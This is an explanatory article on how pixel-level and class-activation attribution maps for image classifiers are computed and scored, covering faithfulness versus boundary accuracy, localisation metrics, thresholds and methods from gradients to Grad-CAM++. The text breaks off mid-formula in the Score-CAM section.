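# How accurately pixel-level and region-based attribution maps trace objects and reflect image classifiers

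## Attribution maps, and the difference between tracing an object and explaining a classifier

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or relevance map, is a heatmap that scores each location in an image by how much it contributed to one output of an image classifier. Researchers use these maps to check what a classifier relies on. For a photograph that a classifier labels "bird", the map might highlight the whole bird, only its beak, or the branch it sits on. Whether the highlight follows the bird's outline and whether it matches the evidence behind the label are different questions that need separate tests. Many evaluations grade maps on the outline, but a crisp, bird-shaped highlight can look like a good explanation even when it doesn't match the evidence the classifier used.

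### How a classifier arrives at a class score

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, and returns one number, the class score, for each class. A final softmax step often turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Each attribution map is for one class score, so the same photograph has one map for "bird" and a different one for "branch".

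Much of the work on attribution maps concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. The resulting grid of responses is a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to all of them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) note in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* that neurons in lower layers detect simple features such as edges and colours, while those in higher layers can detect objects and body parts.

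Convolutional networks lose spatial detail in their deeper layers. By the last convolutional layer, a 224 by 224 pixel image has typically been reduced to a set of 7 by 7 feature maps. Each cell in a map corresponds to a 32 by 32 block of input pixels, although its response also depends on a wider area around that block. The network then combines these maps into the class scores.

Per-pixel methods such as integrated gradients and occlusion score the input pixels. Class activation methods such as Grad-CAM build a map from the feature maps of a late layer and enlarge it to the size of the image. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that such a map has one value per feature-map cell and cannot resolve anything finer. A bird 100 pixels across spans about three cells in each direction, too few to show its neck or tail, however well the map reflects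 the classifier.

### Faithfulness and boundary accuracy

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. It also proposes treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere.

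Nobody can read a network's reasoning directly, so a usable definition of faithfulness has to involve an experiment. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) defines a map as faithful if the regions it ranks as important affect the model's output under a specified intervention. The intervention has to be specified because painting a region grey and blurring it may give different results. Deletion and insertion tests apply this definition by removing or restoring pixels in the order the map ranks them.

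Boundary accuracy is how closely the edge of the highlighted area follows the object's true outline. Measuring it requires only the map and a ground-truth mask, which marks the object's pixels, so the classifier isn't involved. A segmentation program with no connection to the classifier could outline the bird with perfect boundary accuracy without explaining anything about the classifier's decision.

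A faithful map can also trace the object poorly. If a classifier recognises birds by their heads, a faithful map highlights a small area on the head and misses most of the outline. If the classifier relies on the sky, a faithful map highlights the sky instead of the bird. *Noise or Signal* (2020) showed that classifiers can often predict the class from the background alone, and *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) identified twigs and branches as cues that models use for birds. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model that uses grass to identify a cat. A map that highlights the grass would be correct but would score poorly against the cat's outline.

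Annotators can mark where an object is but not what a model used to classify it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human labels at all, partly because a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. If a classifier labels a bird as an aeroplane because of the sky, an outline of the bird doesn't show what the map should highlight. A mask can test faithfulness only when something else guarantees that the evidence the model used lies inside it, as in some synthetic images.

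Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that no cut-off is guaranteed to recover an object's outline, even from a faithful map. They study how to find objects with a classifier trained only on whole-image labels. They divide an image into patches and assume ideal scores: each patch receives the true probability that the image shows the class, given that patch. A cut-off that separates object from background then exists only if every kind of object patch scores at least as high as every kind of background patch.

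Ducks break that condition. Say, with invented numbers, that a patch showing a duck's head scores 0.99, water 0.8 and duck's feet 0.6. A cut-off of 0.9 keeps only the head, 0.7 keeps the head and the water, and 0.5 keeps everything. No value yields the duck. Choe and colleagues split the critical ratio into two factors:

p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] × [p(water) / p(feet)]

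The ratio falls below 1 when pictures of ducks contain so much more water than feet that the second factor cannot compensate. Adding pictures of water without ducks raises p(water) and therefore the ratio. So whether an evidence map can trace the object depends partly on the collection of photographs, and improving the attribution method alone would not change that.

### Scores that compare a map with a mask

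The crudest score looks at one pixel. In the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an annotated object of the right class and a miss if it does not:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The map need not cover the object, but small choices still affect the result. Zhang and colleagues widened the target by 15 pixels to be fairer to class activation maps, which were only 7 cells across. They also blurred several kinds of per-pixel map, which tend to be sparse and noisy. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) observe in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that guessing the centre of the image also does well on many photographs.

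Mass fraction takes in every pixel:

mass fraction = sum of scores inside the mask / sum of all scores

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the mass fraction for bounding boxes as the energy-based pointing game, and *SS-CAM* (2020) adopted it under that name. Arras and colleagues use the same ratio with pixel-level masks and call it relevance mass accuracy. The box version is more lenient because a box around a bird also contains sky. Object size also matters because a map that spreads its score evenly over the image gets a mass fraction equal to the object's share of the image. A mass fraction of 0.5 is therefore impressive for a small bird but poor for one that fills the frame. Arras and colleagues also define relevance rank accuracy, which is the share of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside a mask of K pixels.

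The remaining scores compare two areas, the mask G and the highlighted area P. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides their overlap by their combined area:

IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|

where the bars count pixels. IoU rewards a highlight that fills the object. Arras and colleagues object that a classifier may well rely on only part of it, so the faithful blob on the bird's head gets a low IoU.

IoU is also a weak test of borders, especially on large objects. As *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) explains, an object's interior grows with the square of its width, but its contour grows only in proportion to the width. A highlight that extends 10 pixels past every side of a square 100 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.69, while the same overshoot around a square 400 pixels wide gives 0.91.

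The boundary F-score uses contours only, meaning the mask pixels that touch the background. Precision p is the share of the highlight's contour pixels that lie within d pixels of the object's contour. Recall r is the share of the object's contour pixels that lie within d pixels of the highlight's contour. The score is their harmonic mean:

F = 2pr / (p + r)

The original version pairs contour pixels one to one, while the approximation that Cheng and colleagues use needs less computation and lets several pixels match the same pixel. Some tolerance is necessary because human annotators differ slightly about where an object ends, though seldom by more than 1% of the image diagonal.

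Cheng and colleagues proposed Boundary IoU because the F-score can jump from 1 to 0 over a very small change in the highlight. From each area they keep only the band of its own pixels within d of its contour, and then compute the IoU of the two bands:

Boundary IoU = |G_band ∩ P_band| / |G_band ∪ P_band|

For ordinary photographs, they set the band width d to 2% of the image diagonal, which would be about 6 pixels on a 224-pixel image. If d is very large, the bands fill the areas and the score becomes plain IoU. Boundary IoU gives a perfect score when comparing a solid disc with a ring of width d that has the same outer edge, because their bands are identical. To catch such cases, they report the lower of IoU and Boundary IoU.

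### Thresholds and signs

IoU and the boundary scores need a highlighted area with an edge, which a heatmap has only after someone chooses a threshold. That choice can determine the score. For example, an object might fill a 100 by 100 pixel square, with a heatmap centred on it that has a value of 1.0 in the inner 60 by 60 pixels, 0.6 from there to the object's border, 0.3 from the border out to a 140 by 140 square, and 0 beyond. A threshold of 0.5 recovers the object exactly, for an IoU of 1, but the same map has an IoU of 0.51 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.36 at 0.8.

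Researchers usually rescale each map before thresholding it. Max normalisation divides by the highest score, while min-max normalisation first subtracts the lowest, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. In a map whose scores run from 0.4 to 1, a pixel at 0.6 stays at 0.6 under max normalisation and passes a 0.5 threshold, but drops to 0.33 under min-max and fails it. Subtracting the minimum also changes the mass fraction, because it removes any uniform background score.

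There is no standard threshold. Choe and colleagues list published methods that use 0.2 and 0.15, and Moayeri and colleagues cut their maps at 0.5. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that the best value varies with the architecture and dataset, and that using ground-truth boxes to choose it overestimates performance. Where masks exist, Choe and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using pixel average precision, the area under the curve of precision and recall computed at each threshold. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of object pixels that are highlighted.

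The signs of attribution scores cause a similar problem. Gradient-based per-pixel methods give positive and negative scores, often one for each of a pixel's three colour channels, and the meaning of a negative score depends on the scene. In an example from *SmoothGrad* (2017), a dark ball on a bright background would produce a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. This is a reason to take absolute values, but where the object always has the same colour, as with white digits on black, the sign does carry information about the class.

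The same map can get a mediocre or a perfect mass fraction depending only on how its negative scores are handled. Suppose a map has no negative scores inside the mask and the scores there add up to 6, while outside it the positive scores add up to 4 and the negative scores to −4. With the signs kept, the outside scores cancel and the mass fraction is 1. Keeping only positive scores gives 6/10, or 0.6, and taking absolute values gives 6/14, or about 0.43.

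Papers also differ in how they convert signed attributions to positive values. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to reduce three signed channels to one positive value, so they tried ten ways and reported the best result for each method and metric, which shows every method at its best. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and applies min-max scaling to every map. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) warns that absolute and signed scores are different explanations of the same prediction. Grad-CAM maps contain no negative values, so the choice affects per-pixel methods but not Grad-CAM, and a comparison between them partly measures the effect of the conversion.

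### A worked example

The table gives the scores for three highlights of an object that is a 100 by 100 pixel square in a 224 by 224 image, with d set to 5 pixels. Each highlight has a uniform attribution score inside and zero outside. The boundary F-score is the approximate version, and the Boundary IoU bands are 5 pixels wide.

| Highlight | IoU | Boundary F-score | Boundary IoU | Mass fraction |
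|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 by 120 square, same centre | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outline of the object, 2 pixels wide | 0.08 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 30 by 30 patch at the object's centre | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The large square contains all 10,000 object pixels among its 14,400, so its IoU is 0.69. Its border lies 10 pixels outside the object's on every side, twice the tolerance, so no contour pixels match. The square therefore has a decent IoU but fails on both boundary scores.

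The outline gives the opposite result. It consists of the object's two outermost rings of pixels, which total 784, or 8% of the object. Every contour pixel lies well within tolerance, although one-to-one matching would leave the inner edge of the outline without partners and lower the F-score to about 0.67. Boundary IoU at d = 2 would not count the missing interior, so the outline would score a perfect 1. Taking the lower of this score and ordinary IoU would bring it back to 0.08.

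The small patch is the bird's head again. If the classifier relies on exactly those 900 pixels, the patch is the most faithful map possible, but it scores well only on the mass fraction.

The F-score jumps as the large square shrinks. It is 0 when the margin around the object is 6 pixels and 0.96 when the margin is 5, falling short of 1 because of the corners. Over the same step, IoU rises only from 0.80 to 0.83. At a margin of 2 pixels, the F-score is 1, while Boundary IoU, which lacks the F-score's tolerance, is 0.43.

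Finally, a map with no clear edge might have its highest point inside the object but half of its total score scattered over the background. It would pass the pointing game, as would a map confined to the object, but its mass fraction would be 0.5. An evenly spread map would get 0.2, because the object fills a fifth of the image. The scattered map is therefore more concentrated on the object than an even spread, though much less than its pass in the pointing game suggests.

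## How per-pixel maps are computed

Every per-pixel method estimates how the class score would change if part of the image were different. The methods differ in how large a change they consider, what they replace the pixel with, and whether other pixels change at the same time. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between attribution methods to these kinds of choices and conclude that no method is free of assumptions.

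In the formulas below, F(x) is the class score for the image x, and x_i is the input value for one colour channel of one pixel. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 such values.

### The plain gradient

The simplest map consists of the partial derivatives of the class score:

gradient_i = ∂F(x) / ∂x_i

This is a slope, the rate at which the class score changes when x_i increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all 150,528 slopes with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

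*Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels* (Koh, Samek and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce a pixel's three slopes to one number. The first is to add them. The second is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which discards the signs.

A gradient map marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the class score most, which need not be the pixels that contributed most to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments whose total value in ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second,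 the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.

### Input times gradient

Multiplying each slope by the input value gives the amounts instead:

input times gradient_i = x_i × ∂F(x) / ∂x_i

For the investments, this gives $105,000 and $10,000, which add up to the total. The result is exact because the formula for C is linear. A neural network isn't linear, so the product is only an estimate. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input were set to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same from the photograph down to an input of zero.

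*SmoothGrad* points out that multiplying the gradient by the input always gives an input of 0 a score of 0, so if 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Many networks shift their inputs so that 0 stands for the average colour, so average-coloured pixels score 0 instead. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, even where the gradient has no edge.

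### Integrated gradients

Slopes are misleading where the class score has levelled off, which is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the plain gradient and input times gradient both assign x an attribution of 0, even though the output is 1 only because x was raised from 0.

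Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over a whole path instead of measuring it at one point. The path starts at a baseline image x′, usually black, and runs in a straight line to the photograph x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The input changes from the baseline at α = 0 to the photograph at α = 1. With a black baseline, the input at α = 0.5 is the photograph at half brightness. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise of the function.

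That is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the photograph's class score and the baseline's:

Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

If a photograph scores 0.90 for "bird" and the black baseline image scores 0.01, the 150,528 attributions sum to 0.89. A pixel's score is its share of that increase as all pixels change together from the baseline to the photograph, and it can be negative. A pixel that already matches the baseline scores zero, whatever role it plays in the image.

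In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

With too few steps, the attributions add up to the wrong total. In the one-variable example, five steps evaluate the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The function is rising at only two of these points, so the estimate is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%. If the attributions don't add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires, the sum needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline with a class score near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole score.

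### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

The slope can also change abruptly between images that look the same. *SmoothGrad* tracked one pixel's three slopes while changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the slopes varied widely. A slope measured at a single image therefore depends partly on which of many near-identical images happened to be used.

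SmoothGrad, the method, makes n copies of the photograph, adds different random noise ε_k to each and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) × Σ ∂F(x + ε_k) / ∂x_i, for k = 1 to n

SmoothGrad scores each pixel by averaging its gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Its inventors judged by eye that the noise should have a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works with other gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients.

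VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean:

VarGrad_i = (1/n) × Σ (∂F(x + ε_k) / ∂x_i − SmoothGrad_i)²

VarGrad measures how much the slope varies across the copies. An input whose slope is 5 in every copy gets a SmoothGrad score of 5 and a VarGrad score of 0. If the slope is 5 in half the copies and −5 in the others, the SmoothGrad score is 0 and the VarGrad score is 25. VarGrad scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

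A smoother map isn't necessarily more faithful. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared SmoothGrad maps of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with plain gradient maps of a robust version, trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to the image. As SmoothGrad averaged over more noisy copies of the image, the ordinary network's maps became more similar to the robust network's, by up to about 1.4 times on a standard measure of image similarity. The two networks differ, so a user could mistake the ordinary network's smoothed map for an explanation of the robust one.

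### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides their shares among the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. The quantity it hands down is called relevance. If neuron i has the value x_i and is connected to neuron j above it by the weight w_ij, it contributes z_ij = x_i·w_ij to neuron j. The basic rule divides j's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

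R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

The relevance values in each layer add up to the class score, and a pixel's score is its share of that total.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 3 receives contributions of 5 and −2 from two inputs. The basic rule assigns them 5 and −2. If the contributions had nearly cancelled, the denominator would have been close to zero and the shares enormous, so the ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε:

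R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε·sign(Σ_k z_kj)) × R_j

This sacrifices a little of the exact accounting for numerical stability. Another variant, the αβ-rule, divides the positive contributions z⁺ and the negative contributions z⁻ separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α·z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj + β·z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj) × R_j

Here α + β = 1, with α positive and β zero or negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the two inputs in the example get 3 and 0. With α = 2 and β = −1, they get 6 and −3. All of these splits add up to 3, so conservation alone doesn't determine how much credit each input should get.

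Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule gives the same result as input times gradient if all the network's nonlinearities are ReLUs and ε is negligible. In their version, a neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs, absorbs part of the relevance. For many convolutional networks, an ε-rule map is therefore the same as an input-times-gradient map, while an αβ-rule map can look different.

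### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers part of the image with a square window W, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score drops:

occlusion score of W = F(x) − F(x with W filled in)

The window then moves by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and the process repeats until the window has covered the whole image. Each position requires one forward pass. A positive score means that the classifier's output for the class is lower without that region, and a negative score means that it is higher.

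Occlusion is a borderline case among per-pixel methods because it scores windows rather than individual pixels. With a window of p pixels and a stride of s, a 224-pixel image has ⌊(224 − p)/s⌋ + 1 window positions in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding down. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) used 50-pixel windows with a stride of 25, which would give a 7 by 7 grid on a 224-pixel image, the same size as a typical Grad-CAM map. A stride of 1 gives a value for nearly every pixel, but neighbouring values come from windows that overlap almost completely, so the map is smooth rather than detailed.

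Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of window size on pictures of a tennis ball against a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because enough of the ball always remained visible for the classifier to recognise it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted square grew with the window and became larger than the ball, because a larger window can hide the ball from more positions. A 53-pixel window hides a 19-pixel ball completely from 35 positions along each axis and touches it from 71, so the highlight should be between 35 and 71 pixels wide.

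The best window size therefore depends on the size of the object, which the user of a map may not know. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared windows from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 to balance sharpness and smoothness. When Bansal and colleagues varied a 53-pixel window by one pixel in either direction, the maps stayed almost the same, but their localization scores had a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean.

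The fill also affects the result. Grey, black and the average colour are common choices, but all of them can add a sharp-edged square to the photograph, and a drop in the score may be partly due to that square. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions inpainting as an alternative, in which a generative model fills the window with plausible content.

Ancona and colleagues show that when the occlusion window covers a single input value x_i and replaces it with zero, the occlusion score is x_i times the average slope as x_i alone goes from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients with a black baseline encoded as zero also multiplies x_i by an average slope, but takes that average as all inputs go from zero to their actual values together. This difference determines the result in the two-input example below.

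### RISE

RISE, short for randomised input sampling for explanation, covers many random regions at a time instead of one window. It draws a coarse grid, typically 7 by 7, and randomly sets each cell to 0 (hidden) or 1 (visible). It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which turns the hard borders between cells into gradual transitions, and shifts the result by a few pixels so that the cells don't always fall in the same place. Multiplying the image by this mask fades the hidden areas towards the average colour. After running the classifier on N masked images, RISE averages the masks, weighted by the class scores:

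RISE_i = 1 / (N × E[M]) × Σ F(x ⊙ M_k) × M_k(i), for k = 1 to N

Here M_k(i) is the value of mask k at pixel i, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value. The score is roughly the average class score over the masked images in which pixel i was visible. Because this is an average rather than a drop in class score, an irrelevant pixel gets roughly the average class score of all masked images, not zero.

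RISE gives every pixel its own value, but its masks have cells 32 pixels wide, so the map can't show much detail smaller than that. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, note that changing single pixels rarely affects a prediction, because the information in an image lies mostly in relationships between many pixels. Methods like RISE therefore need coarse masks in practice.

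In their own experiments, they recombined the components of RISE and similar methods in over 300 ways and scored the resulting maps with a combination of the deletion and insertion tests. The formula that turns class scores into attributions made little difference. The number of random masks mattered more, though most of the gain came from the first few hundred. With RISE's formula, the average score rose from 16.0% with 50 masks to 22.9% with 400 and 25.6% with the 4,000 or 8,000 used in the original method.

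### One function, different answers

The two-input function F = min(x1 + x2, 1), evaluated at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), is enough to distinguish these methods. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show how methods miss saturated evidence. In a photograph, the inputs could be a bird's head and its wing pattern, either of which is enough for the label.

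| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | about 0 | about 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, each input visible half the time | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, and F stops rising at a sum of 1, so both slopes are zero. Multiplying the slopes by the inputs therefore also gives zero, as does the ε-rule. SmoothGrad averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, and a copy has a nonzero slope only if the noise lowers the sum by more than 1, which happens in about one of 5,000 copies.

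Integrated gradients follows the path (α, α), along which F = min(2α, 1). The slope of F with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5. The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires.

Occlusion compares F(1, 1) with F(0, 1). Both are 1 because x2 alone is enough to keep F at 1, so x1 gets a score of 0. The same happens to x2 when it alone is removed. A window that covered both inputs would get a score of 1. RISE detects both inputs because a quarter of its masks hide them together. F is 1 whenever x1 is visible, so x1 gets a score of 1. A third input with no effect on F would still score 0.75, so the relevant inputs can be identified only by their higher scores relative to the rest.

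The zeros are all correct, because changing either input slightly, or removing just one of them, leaves F unchanged. But a zero does not prove that the classifier made no use of the input.

### What the maps look like

Gradient-based maps of photographs typically consist of scattered bright points, which are denser on the object than elsewhere but seldom fill it. A few inputs have far larger gradients than the rest and can leave the map almost entirely black, so *SmoothGrad* caps the values at the 99th percentile before displaying them. Ancona and colleagues observed that neighbouring pixels differ much more in gradient-based maps than in occlusion maps, which consist of smooth blobs. RISE maps are the most diffuse. On a concentration scale where 0 is perfectly even, *Does Explainability Transfer?* measured 0.02 to 0.04 for RISE and 0.61 to 0.65 for integrated gradients.

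Some of the scatter comes from the classifier. Bansal and colleagues found that unsmoothed gradient maps show structure, such as the outline of a goblet, when the network has been trained to withstand adversarial changes. The same formula produces noise for ordinary networks.

The bright points tend to gather on edges and texture, often inside the object. In the examples of Koh and colleagues, LRP highlights a car's windows but not the outer edge of its roof, and most methods highlight a cat's face rather than its outline. To test whether the classifier relies less on outlines, they gave random colours to the pixels on hand-drawn outlines. The average class score fell from 10.20 to 7.73. Doing the same to an equal number of pixels with the highest LRP scores lowered it to 1.73. Part of this gap could be an effect of the test, because random specks inside an object may disturb a classifier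 more than a speckled outline. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that these maps miss the outline partly because the classifier relies more on other parts of the object.

### Computing cost

How long a method takes depends mainly on how many times it runs the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, timed attribution methods on 1,000 images and eight networks, using a single graphics processor. The table includes Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and the superpixel method LIME for comparison.

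| Method | Work per image | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | one gradient per noisy copy | 0.021 s |
| Input times gradient | one gradient | 0.022 s |
| Grad-CAM++ | one gradient, to a late layer | 0.024 s |
| Grad-CAM | one gradient, to a late layer | 0.027 s |
| Plain gradient | one gradient | 0.032 s |
| VarGrad | one gradient per noisy copy | 0.040 s |
| AttnLRP (LRP for transformers, one network only) | one modified backward pass | 0.057 s |
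| Integrated gradients | one gradient per step | 0.48 s |
| RISE | one forward pass per mask | 0.67 s |
| LIME | one forward pass per masked image | 1.49 s |
| Occlusion | one forward pass per position | 11.0 s |

The small differences at the top of the table mean little. SmoothGrad can't really take less time than a single plain gradient, since it averages several. The table also omits the window size, stride and numbers of steps or copies, which can change the order. With a 29-pixel window, for example, a stride of 3 requires 4,356 forward passes on a 224-pixel image, while a stride of 12 requires 289.

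The large differences in speed matter in practice. At these speeds, computing maps for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would take about 22 minutes with Grad-CAM, under 7 hours with integrated gradients and more than 6 days with occlusion.

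## How class activation maps and superpixel maps are computed

Region-based methods score areas instead of single pixels. Class activation methods such as Grad-CAM score the cells of a late network layer, so the network's architecture fixes the size and position of the areas. Superpixel methods such as LIME divide the photograph into segments, usually along changes in colour, and score each segment.

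### CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that end in global average pooling. Such a network reduces each feature map of its last convolutional layer to its average and computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Let A_k(i,j) be the value of feature map k in cell (i,j), Z the number of cells and w_k the weight of feature map k for the class. Leaving out the constant bias, the class score is

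F(x) = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) × Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so this equals

F(x) = (1/Z) × Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k × A_k(i,j)]

The expression in brackets has one value per cell, and those values are the map:

CAM(i,j) = Σ_k w_k × A_k(i,j)

If a cell has a value of 3 in a feature map for beaks and 1 in a feature map for fur, and those maps have weights of 2 and −1 for "bird", the cell's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The average of the cell scores across the map equals the class score.

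Many networks of the time ended in fully connected layers, which give every cell its own weight, so the derivation didn't apply to them. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling and retrained the networks, which usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They preferred the average to the maximum because every additional part of an object that a network detects raises the average, whereas detecting one part can be enough for a high maximum.

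### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* removed the need for retraining by taking the weights from gradients. Backpropagation from the class score to the chosen layer gives a slope for every cell of every feature map. The average slope becomes the weight of the feature map:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂F/∂A_k(i,j)

Grad-CAM(i,j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × A_k(i,j))

The Grad-CAM paper argues for the ReLU on the grounds that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and reports that maps without it sometimes spread beyond the chosen class. The ReLU also prevents a Grad-CAM map from showing evidence against a class. Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

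In a network with global average pooling, the slope is w_k/Z in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor that rescaling removes. This applies to ResNet-50, one of the networks researchers test most often.

The formula works at any convolutional layer, and earlier layers have finer grids. But in the Grad-CAM paper's tests on a ResNet, maps from shallower layers distinguished classes less well, so the last convolutional layer became the usual choice.

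### Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and HiResCAM

Most later class activation methods keep the weighted sum. A review of 57 papers, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), found that most methods differ in how they compute the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the map.

Grad-CAM++ was a response to photographs with several objects of one class, where Grad-CAM often misses some of them. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, explain the problem with three feature maps of 80 cells each. They respond to parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the slope is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest pattern almost disappears from the map. Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive slopes and gives each its own coefficient a_k(i,j):

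weight_k = Σ_ij a_k(i,j) × ReLU(∂Y/∂A_k(i,j)), with Y = exp(F)

a_k(i,j) = Y″ / (2Y″ + Y‴ × Σ_ab A_k(a,b))

Here Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives of Y with respect to A_k(i,j). If the network consists of linear and ReLU layers, and g is the slope of F at that cell, the coefficient simplifies to

a_k(i,j) = 1 / (2 + g × Σ_ab A_k(a,b))

In their illustration, Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose coefficients that give all three patterns equal weight. The actual formula only partly evens out the weights. With the same numbers, it gives weights proportional to 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, so the largest is 1.8 times the smallest instead of 7.5 times.

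Grad-CAM++ maps therefore have high values over more of the object than Grad-CAM maps do. On photographs with bounding boxes, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured an average IoU of 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM at a threshold of 0.25. At a threshold of 0, the averages were 0.34 and 0.33, so much of the gain came from raising values in areas that Grad-CAM already highlighted faintly. Grad-CAM++ also differs from CAM on networks with global average pooling, where CAM splits the class score exactly. CAM counts a feature map with a negative weight against the class, while Grad-CAM++ gives it a weight of zero.

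*Score-CAM* does without gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and uses the result M_k as a mask:

weight_k = F(x ⊙ M_k)

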